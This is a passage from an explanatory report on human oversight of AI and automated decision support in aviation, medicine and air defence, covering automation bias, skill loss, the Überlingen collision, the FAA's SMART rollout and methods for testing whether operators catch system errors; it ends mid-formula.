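Besides skill, operators need knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to intervene at once has no time for this and must decide with very little information. Practising takeovers in a simulator can keep the skill fresh, but it can't give a pilot knowledge of the last half hour of the current flight.

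Sherry and Bashatah give the loss of Air France Flight 447 as an example. The aircraft was flying through a storm over the ocean at night when ice intermittently blocked its airspeed sensors. The sensors' readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand while making sense of a stream of error messages. A controller whose planning tool suddenly fails faces a similar combination of tasks, although an autopilot is not a decision-support system.

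Decision support should cause less skill loss, because the operator still makes each decision. Manzey and colleagues found some evidence for this when they gave students one of three aids. One only diagnosed faults, one also listed the necessary actions, and one carried out those actions once the student approved them. After two hours with an aid, all the students returned to manual work. Those who had carried out the actions themselves controlled the oxygen better than before, while those whose aid had done it for them got slightly worse. Diagnostic accuracy did not fall significantly in any group. The researchers call the evidence of skill loss weak, and two hours is too short to show how a skill fades over years.

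Bainbridge suggested giving operators practice through a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or through simulator sessions if that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. Written procedures can't cover every fault either, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

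### Is AI eroding doctors' skills?

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether it was done with AI. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

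The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for about 28 years on average.

The study can't establish that the AI caused the drop because it had no comparison centres that carried on without AI, and the patients differed between the two periods. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower detection, but it included more men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made the estimated effect slightly larger, but other differences may remain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

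Workload is another possible explanation. In expert reactions published by the Science Media Centre (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with and without AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. They found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after the AI arrived (0.063) as before (0.062), so there is no sign in the study that they missed more of the most worrying growths.

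A later trial followed doctors before, during and after they used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of the AI |
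|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI had not helped these doctors, so they may not have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were still learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

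Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may come from a habit that disappears when doctors stop using AI. That would only partly reassure a hospital that uses AI every day, because its doctors would still have the habit on the day the system fails.

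Training with AI might even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of six doctors. Those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than those who had trained conventionally. With so few doctors, the difference could easily come from who they were or who taught them.

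None of these studies measured how often doctors caught what the AI missed. Catching those misses depends partly on being able to search well without AI, but a doctor who searches carefully when the software is off may search less when it is on. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when they used the AI. A test of doctors' skill would therefore need to include cases in which the AI is running and misses something.

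### Training with failures of the aid

The simplest training is to tell people that a system can fail. Letting them experience a failure seems to work better, though the benefit is narrow.

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people on an earlier version of the life-support task. Some trainees met false diagnoses from the aid during training, while the others were only told that it could fail. Those who had met false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. It is much less certain whether the training affected commission errors, in which people follow a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the participants, or five people, made this error in the test. If each group had 12 members, the difference between the groups would have been statistically significant only if all five were in the same group.

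A companion experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested a different kind of failure in training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all participants that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. The 100-minute test that followed contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. The results cover 23 engineering students.

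| Behaviour in the test | Met missed faults in training | Only told that the aid could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Did not notice the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Training in which the aid missed faults greatly reduced omission errors the first time it later missed one, but had no visible effect on commission errors. Trainees still trusted the aid's diagnosis when it did raise an alert. Training with false diagnoses had the opposite effect. In a 2006 report on that kind of training, the same researchers found that people checked the diagnoses more carefully but looked at the readings no more often when the aid raised no alert. Training therefore needs to include both kinds of failure.

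By the second missed fault, the group that had only been told about failures did almost as well as the other group. Experiencing one real miss had taught them roughly what the others had learned in training. The training is therefore useful for catching the first failure, which may be the only one that matters in a cockpit.

However, trainees who had met missed faults opened about a third more readings while the aid was silent, which takes attention from other work. Bahner and colleagues did not report whether the training made people reject correct diagnoses, which could cancel out the benefit. The test took place on the same day as the training and contained three failures in under two hours. An operator who does not meet another failure for a year may have gone back to old habits by then. Raising the failure rate in live work would remind operators that the system can fail, but Bainbridge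 warns that they would then stop trusting it.

Checking more also does not guarantee that operators will catch the error. In the 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Some students seem to have looked at the evidence without taking it in, as those who followed the aid's wrong advice had spent less time on each reading than those who caught the error.

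Training that only rewards people for opening the right screens could therefore teach them to do so without taking in what the screens show. Bainbridge noticed the same problem with operators who had to keep a log, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Instructors could instead ask trainees to say what a reading should show if the advice is right, before they look at it. Trainees would then have to compare the reading with their prediction, although these experiments did not test this method.

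Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments support this if "prevent" means eliminate, but they also show that some training reduces the bias. For example, Skitka reduced commission errors just by explaining the two types of error.

There is little direct evidence yet on training people to catch errors made by learned models. General lessons in AI literacy did not protect the doctors in the trial that Sánchez reviewed. Those lessons resemble the warnings given to the less successful groups in the life-support experiments, but nobody has shown that this is why the lessons failed.

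Airlines are starting to use more specific training. Sarikaya and colleagues describe scenarios in which the AI's output is ambiguous, degraded or in conflict with other information, followed by a structured debriefing. They list behaviours an instructor could assess, such as checking a recommendation against the operational situation and clearly voicing disagreement with it. This approach is sensible and resembles the failure-exposure experiments, but the study did not measure whether trained staff caught more errors.

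### Accountability, workload and a second person

Few studies have tested whether holding people accountable makes them check, though it is often proposed. The healthcare studies reviewed by Strong and colleagues often discussed accountability but rarely evaluated it. Formal accountability made no significant difference to the pilots in Mosier's experiment.

What people are accountable for may matter more than how much accountability they have. If a hospital makes doctors write a justification when they override an alert but not when they accept one, accepting takes less effort and carries less risk of blame, even when the alert is wrong. The Turkish Airlines interviews suggest that staff are also less willing to challenge AI-informed decisions when they don't know who is responsible for those decisions, especially in hierarchical settings.

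Having to check the system also adds work, sometimes enough to outweigh its help. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. Workload can also rise sharply when the aid fails. When the students in Manzey's experiment returned to manual control, they rated their workload higher, and the increase was largest among those whose aid had been doing the most. An employer that uses decision support to give each operator more patients or aircraft uses up the spare time operators would need to correct an error.

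A second person can take over some of that load, but may be no better at noticing the error. Skitka's pairs made as many errors as people working alone, and Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias affects teams too. The case for a second person is stronger once someone has noticed a problem, because one person can then keep the aircraft or the patient stable while the other finds out what went wrong.

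In the air traffic example, a second controller could look for a free altitude while the first confirmed that the aid had missed the conflict. This would save ten seconds and bring the total time to exactly 100 seconds, leaving no margin and no time for the two to talk. The longest delay would still be the 35 seconds before anyone notices, which a second controller can shorten only by watching the traffic independently of the aid.

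## How are human-in-the-loop arrangements built in aviation and other safety-critical work?

Whether an operator can correct an error in time depends partly on what the system does while the operator is still deciding. Safety-critical work uses three basic arrangements, usually in combination.

With separate approval, the software proposes an action and nothing happens until a person accepts it, which is a human in the loop in the strict sense. With a veto, the software goes ahead unless a person stops it, which many writers call a human on the loop. In the air traffic experiment at Delft, for example, the software carried out its advice after 30 seconds if the participant did nothing. A safety net is a separate system that monitors for danger from any cause and warns or acts at the last moment. It can catch an error that both the operator and the decision-support system have missed.

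Approval and veto differ most when the operator is too busy to respond. Suppose an operator doesn't respond to 100 recommendations, 95 of which are right. A system that needs approval delays the 95 good actions and prevents the five bad ones, while a system that acts unless vetoed carries out all 100 on time. Approval is the safer default if a bad action does more than 19 times as much harm as delaying a good one. It is an easy choice for a change to tomorrow's flight schedule, because a few minutes' delay does almost no harm. When a missile may be approaching, the same delay can be fatal, so designers are tempted to settle for a veto.

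### How aviation layers its protection

Several layers keep two airliners apart, and each has less time than the one before.

| Layer | Time before a possible collision | What the software provides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic planning | Hours or days | Changes to schedules and routes | Traffic managers |
| Air traffic control | Several minutes | Predicted conflicts, at some centres | Controller |
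| Short-term conflict alert | Up to about two minutes | A warning on the controller's screen | Controller |
| TCAS traffic advisory | 20 to 48 seconds | A warning of nearby traffic | Pilots look for it and get ready |
| TCAS resolution advisory | 15 to 35 seconds | An instruction such as "climb" | Pilots fly it |

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is conventional software on board the aircraft. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It calculates distance and closing speed from the timing of the replies, then divides distance by speed to get the time left before a possible collision. Two aircraft 12 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 48 seconds left, which is when the first warning sounds at high altitude. If the danger remains, the units on the two aircraft coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so one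 crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

On most aircraft the pilots then fly the manoeuvre themselves, which makes TCAS a decision-support system. Some Airbus models can fly it automatically, but the pilots can override the automation.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a working traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). The German accident investigators' 2004 report describes the sequence of events.

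| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev again to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide |

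The Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller's instruction would have taken the Tupolev beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, and TCAS would almost certainly have separated them if the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS instructed. The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given the crews. He believed he had solved the problem and turned to another aircraft at a second workstation.

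One of the Tupolev's pilots noticed the contradiction and pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the crew had no clear rule for settling the disagreement. Their operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the more important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. The investigators found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller gives the opposite instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller stops giving that aircraft instructions that affect its flight path until the conflict is over.

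Under this rule, pilots follow advice without checking it first, a habit that causes commission errors elsewhere. The rule makes sense for TCAS because pilots have no time for a proper check, and because a pilot who follows their own judgement can cancel out the other crew's correct manoeuvre. TCAS also has one narrow task, which engineers can test in very large numbers of simulated encounters. A captain choosing a diversion airport has more time and often has information the software lacks, so the same rule would suit a diversion aid poorly.

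### When the layers fail together

Several protections were already missing at Überlingen. One controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. A controller at the Karlsruhe centre saw the conflict and tried to call but could not get through.

Suppose three layers each miss one in 100 dangerous situations. If they fail independently, all three miss the same situation one time in a million. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as maintenance, disables two of the layers in one situation in 1,000. The remaining layer still misses one in 100 of those, which adds ten misses per million. The total rises from one to about 11 per million, although each layer looks almost as reliable as before when tested by itself.

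Even TCAS is not fully independent of air traffic control, because both rely on transponders. In 2006 a business jet and a Boeing 737 collided over Brazil, killing the 154 people on the airliner. The jet's transponder was not working, so TCAS could not protect either aircraft and controllers had no reliable altitude for the jet.

An AI planning tool and a human reviewer can share a weakness. If the reviewer checks a recommendation against the weather forecast that the tool used, both will miss an error in the forecast.

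### Who holds authority at each EASA level

EASA sorts AI systems into Level 1 (assistance to people), Level 2 (teaming between people and AI), and Level 3 (advanced automation). Each level has two parts, which differ in how much authority the user keeps. The examples below are versions of the imaginary diversion aid.

| Level | What the aid might do | The captain's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Marks airports with strong crosswinds | Full |
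| 1B | Ranks the airports | Full |
| 2A | Enters the new route once the captain has chosen | Full |
| 2B | Changes the route itself while the captain supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Diverts the flight and alerts a person if it needs help | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Diverts the flight with nobody supervising | None |

Decision support, as used here, covers 1A and 1B. At 2A the captain still decides, but the software carries out part of the action. The main change is at 2B, where the captain supervises instead of deciding and has to notice an error after the software has begun to act on it.

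A captain with full authority can still miss an error. All the pilots in Zhang's experiment had full authority, and most of those given only recommendations still chose Hanover. A regulator can use the levels to decide who may overrule the system, but has to find out separately whether those people notice when it needs overruling.

### From guidance to law in Europe

EASA's concept paper helps companies prepare for approval, but it is not law. In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first proposal for turning such guidance into formal specifications, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal sets out a general framework for trustworthy AI. It covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, which excludes systems that would act with little or no supervision. EASA scheduled a second proposal for 2026 to fit the framework into the rules for particular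 parts of aviation. Until those rules exist, companies have a general description of what EASA will look for, but no complete requirements for a specific system such as a controller's planning tool.

The proposal also helps apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

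Most of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to AI covered by the EU's main aviation safety law, Regulation 2018/1139. Instead, Article 108 of the Act amends that law. When the European Commission writes aviation rules on AI that serves as a safety component, it must now take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. An aircraft maker's legal duty will therefore come from the aviation rules. The Commission does not have to copy the Act's requirements, so the practical effect of Article 14 will depend on how those rules are worded.

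One practical advantage of this indirect route is that aviation rules can state when a pilot may overrule a system and when the pilot must follow it. A general right to disregard the system, if applied literally to TCAS, would bring back the confusion at Überlingen.

Article 14 helps less with detecting errors. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak defence, particularly against omission errors, which the explanations in Skitka's work did not reduce.

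### The FAA's human factors guidance

*Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) is US guidance written specifically for decision support in air traffic work. It covers systems that generate alerts, help to diagnose faults or recommend ways to resolve a conflict. These systems are used in air traffic control, traffic flow management and the maintenance of the FAA's own equipment.

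The intended readers include human factors specialists, developers, and the engineers and programme managers who buy such systems for the FAA. Buyers can ask for evidence about operators before signing a contract, whereas after delivery the FAA may be able to change only training and procedures.

### SMART in service

The FAA's largest current test of these ideas is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART is part of a 12-year, $875 million contract that the FAA awarded to Air Space Intelligence in June 2026. The same company makes Flyways, the route planner that Alaska Airlines' dispatchers began trying out in 2020. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) presents the airline, which operates roughly 1,500 flights a day, as an example of how the FAA's plan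 might work.

The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing, to predict where congestion will develop and recommend changes to schedules and routes, sometimes days ahead. It does not separate aircraft, which remains the controllers' responsibility.

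Limited use of SMART, the FAA's AI-supported air traffic tool, began around Washington on 21 September 2026. The FAA said at the time that its staff must review the tool's recommendations (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). By November the review had several stages. FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them.

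This is separate approval, and it suits the task because people have time in the morning to decide on a plan for the afternoon. The stages could also catch different errors. A specialist in Washington can see that a change would move congestion from one region to another, while a local manager may know that a taxiway has just closed.

However, the stages may not be independent, because a recommendation reaches a local manager only after two groups of colleagues have let it through. Suppose SMART makes 80 bad recommendations. If each of three reviewers catches half of the errors that reach them, ten get through. If the second and third reviewers are less careful because someone has already checked, and each catches only a tenth, about 32 get through.

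It is also not entirely clear whether controllers or their managers make the final decision. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, quotes a New York Times report that controllers can "heed or ignore" the recommendations. According to Ryan, local managers decide. Both can be true if controllers may still refuse a plan that their managers have accepted. Lawmakers have asked the FAA whether controllers can do so.

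### What is public about catching SMART's errors

The FAA has said who reviews SMART's recommendations, but it has not explained in its fact sheet or reported statements how those reviewers would recognise a bad one. These sources do not include an error rate, the share of recommendations that staff reject, or a description of what reviewers see alongside a recommendation, such as the system's confidence or the data it lacked.

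The FAA's announced results do not fill this gap. In the 50 days to 10 November, SMART helped to reroute 180 flights, fewer than four a day, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. The accepted recommendations therefore seem to have been useful on average, though some of the flights may have lost time. The figures also leave out recommendations that staff rejected and congestion that SMART failed to predict.

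Errors in this kind of planning are hard to see even afterwards. If SMART predicts that a sector will be too busy and the FAA reroutes ten flights around it, the sector stays quiet whether or not the prediction was right. The SafeOPS go-around tool had the same problem. The FAA could learn more from predictions that nobody acted on, because it could compare them with the traffic that later appeared.

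When SMART fails to predict congestion, the error is easier to notice because the congestion still happens. Controllers then have to deal with it as they do now, but they could be less ready if managers had planned the day's staffing around SMART's forecast.

### The dispute over the rollout

The FAA argues for SMART on the grounds that the present system handles problems too late. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in the FAA's contract announcement that air traffic staff knowingly manage thousands of scheduling conflicts every day, which end up as delays. Resolving them before departure should reduce congestion and controllers' workload. If it does, SMART could improve safety even though it plans traffic and does not separate aircraft, because controllers will have more time to notice other errors.

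Critics in Congress mainly object to the lack of published evidence. On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend SMART until it had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They wanted to know how SMART would perform in severe weather or an equipment outage (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*). Representative April McClain Delaney, who led the group, asked the FAA to "explain who is accountable when something goes wrong". The lawmakers also asked whether the FAA records when staff override a recommendation, because those records are needed to measure how well human review works.

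Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported on 2 October that a conversation with the FAA's Bedford had eased some of Representative Don Beyer's worries. Beyer still joined the request for a pause a week later, according to Shepardson (2026), in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*.

Rather than pause, the FAA extended SMART on 10 November, 50 days after launch, to all 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic. It had planned a 90-day evaluation, which would have lasted until 20 December if it began at launch. Its announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. The FAA may have had good internal evidence by then, but outsiders could not judge it.

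On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote that they still had no substantive proof that the FAA had properly validated the system before expanding it, and asked for a reply by 30 November (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. If the reports are true, the retaliation is a problem for error detection as well as for the employees, because developers depend on staff to report odd software behaviour.

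The same letter mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA attributes the stop to a telecommunications failure and has ruled out SMART as a contributor, because SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That separation protects against some technical failures, but not against a bad plan that people approve, because the controllers' own managers then pass the plan on to them.

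### What controllers' and pilots' associations want

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the US controllers' union, accepts the idea of better planning but objects to how the FAA introduced SMART. Before the rollout, NATCA's president, Nick Daniels, described SMART as a way to plan ahead and said that people would continue to separate aircraft. *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the union had no part in the design, testing or implementation. Major airlines did take part and largely support SMART, though some in the industry had worried that it was not mature enough.

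Airlines know a lot about schedules and fuel, but controllers are more likely to know which routes look efficient on a national map and are hard to manage during a thunderstorm. By leaving out the controllers' union, the FAA lost an obvious source of such cases, though it may still have consulted some controllers.

*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper by the European and international pilots' federations (ECA and IFALPA), says that AI should give a pilot only options, "never a fixed outcome". The pilot should be able to see how the system selected the options and how confident it is in them, and to override any automation that acts on them. The paper also says that controllers and maintenance staff should be able to audit, adjust and challenge a system's output.

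The demand for options makes sense for a diversion but not for an emergency like the one at Überlingen. TCAS gives each crew one instruction. Choosing from three would delay the crews by seconds and could lead both to pick the same direction. TCAS is not AI of the kind the federations have in mind, but a future collision-avoidance system could be.

Two other demands from ECA and IFALPA would help more directly with errors. The federations want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what a system showed a person at any moment, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the person could have caught the mistake. They also want regulators to certify AI to the same standard as other aviation equipment, and they consider "black box" systems unsuitable for safety functions. Applied strictly, this position would exclude many learned models, because engineers can record their calculations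 but not fully explain them. The federations would probably accept that. Developers tend to reply that extensive testing can justify using a model even if nobody can interpret its inner workings.

### Patriot and Aegis crews

Operators in military air defence can have very little time to veto an automated decision. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the US Army's Patriot missile system with the US Navy's Aegis. Both systems track and classify aircraft and missiles, and both can fire with different degrees of automation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the two services developed very different practices for using similar technology. The Army relied more on Patriot's automatic operation, while the Navy relied more on the crew's own decisions and emphasised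 training them to understand the system.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had misclassified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They therefore had little chance to recognize the error and hold fire.

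A second accident came ten days later, when a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The crew's safeguard had been keeping the launchers on standby, and the order removed it. People who supervise a system with a veto need to know exactly which of their actions will let it proceed.

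The crew of an Aegis ship can set rules in advance for which threats the system may engage, and nothing can launch until someone turns a physical switch. This combines a veto with a separate approval, which the crew can give before the fastest threats appear.

The worst Aegis accident happened with people in charge. The crew of the USS Vincennes rejected largely correct data and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The CSET comparison therefore supports the Navy's approach to automation bias but does not show that it produces fewer errors overall. The crews' habits were also not the only difference, since Patriot crews in 2003 faced incoming ballistic missiles and had poor communications.

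### AI as a second reader in radiology

Radiologists have more time than missile crews, so they can have a more independent check. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram separately, and if either sees something suspicious, they discuss it with colleagues. AI can replace one of the two readers. The remaining radiologist then forms an opinion without seeing the AI's, unlike the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who saw a suggested category as they read.

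In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (2023), Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues tested this with 55,581 women in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI system read each woman's images. The researchers then counted how many cancers each combination of readers would have found.

| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
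| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The AI alone found 246 of the 269 cancers. Adding one radiologist raised that to 261, so the radiologist caught 15 of the AI's 23 misses, or about two-thirds. That is a much higher share than in most experiments where people could see the AI's advice, though the 269 excludes cancers that all three readers missed. Two people were also still reading every scan at the time. A radiologist who knows that the only other reader is a very accurate AI might become less careful over the years.

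Independent reading takes longer, since the radiologist has to read the whole scan with no help. In a quicker arrangement, one radiologist reads the scan first and then switches on the AI's marks. This was the official way to use older detection software in the United States. Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, found that the software did not improve accuracy in routine use. Among radiologists who read some scans with it and some without it, the odds of finding a cancer that was present were about half as high with the software. The study was observational, so the two sets of scans may have differed. One possible explanation is that radiologists searched less thoroughly because they knew the marks were coming. Double reading avoids part of this problem, because the programme records each reader's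 opinion separately.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that many oversight rules do more harm than good. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect, because they follow wrong advice and override right advice. He also argues that the policies still reassure people that somebody is in control, so agencies can adopt flawed systems without having to defend them.

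When an error does harm, the blame tends to fall on the person who approved the output instead of those who built or bought the system. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the system goes into use.

Much of this applies to the dispute over SMART. The statement that FAA staff must review every recommendation shows who decides, but not whether SMART is accurate or whether reviewers catch its mistakes. The lawmakers have asked for that evidence. The argument also applies to Article 14 if a developer treats a stop button as proof that somebody will know when to press it.

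One reply to Green is that poor oversight can still be better than none. A radiologist who catches two-thirds of the AI's misses prevents harm, even if a policy promised more. Green's evidence also comes largely from areas like criminal justice and welfare, where agencies often adopted software with little testing and may never learn that a decision was wrong. Aviation already demands some of what he proposes. Regulators approve equipment such as TCAS after testing, and accident investigators look beyond the last person at the controls. After the Überlingen mid-air collision, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company, whose night staffing had left one controller working alone.

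In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argues that institutions should check human overseers too, because they can be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He also separates oversight that forms part of a decision from oversight that corrects a decision afterwards. A local manager who approves a SMART plan provides the first kind, and an auditor who later compares SMART's predictions with the traffic provides the second. The auditor has more time and can see patterns across thousands of cases, but can't stop a bad plan before it is used.

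These replies weaken the case for abandoning human oversight, but they do not meet Green's demand for evidence. Although TCAS had passed extensive technical testing before 2002, the tests did not establish what a crew would do when a controller contradicted the system.

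## How can one test whether operators catch the system's errors?

A model's accuracy shows how many errors will reach the operator, but not how many the operator will stop. Testing only the model would not have revealed that, in the opening example, one operator reduced the number of wrong decisions and the other increased it, even though both used the same system.

Asking operators how much they trust the system doesn't show whether they catch its errors. An operator can have a sensible level of trust overall and still accept recommendations that are wrong. People also misjudge how AI affects their own work. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by the nonprofit METR in which software developers with AI tools took 19% longer to finish tasks but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools of 2025 are out of date, but people may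 misjudge their performance with better tools too.

### The basic protocol

The simplest adequate test records the operator's own first judgement, the system's advice and the operator's final decision for each case. Researchers use cases with known answers and deliberately make some of the advice wrong. These errors should include missing alerts as well as bad recommendations, because omission errors occur when operators miss a problem that the system failed to flag.

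Here are invented results for 200 cases with two possible answers each. The advice is right in 160 cases and wrong in 40.

| First judgement | Advice | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 128 | 127 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| **Total** | | **200** | **163** | **37** |

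Accuracy rose from 75% before the advice to 81.5% after it, but the advice also introduced errors. In 22 cases the operator was right at first and the advice was wrong, and the advice misled the operator in eight of them (36%). In 32 cases the operator was wrong at first and the advice was right, and the operator corrected the judgement in 20 of them (63%). A designer needs both rates, because a change to the display might improve one and worsen the other. Dividing the eight harmful changes by all 200 cases would give only 4%, which would understate how often wrong advice misleads operators who were initially right.

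Asking operators to record a first judgement before they see the advice is a form of cognitive forcing. If they will see the advice immediately in live work, such a test may overstate how many errors they catch. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning operators to see the advice at once or to work without it, on the same cases. They can't count individual changes of mind this way, but they can compare how often each group gets the seeded cases right.

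It also helps to record when the operator noticed a problem, what they thought it was and what they did about it. A captain who rejects the system's suggestion of Hanover and then picks an airport with a short runway has detected an error but failed to correct it. Scoring only the final decision would not distinguish this captain from one who never noticed the error.

### Sensitivity and criterion

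Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using it to study human oversight. Their "signal" is an error by the system, which the overseer has to report without also reporting too many correct outputs as errors.

Let *H* be the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects and *F* the share of right advice that they reject. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.02) is −2.05. Sensitivity and criterion are then

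*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

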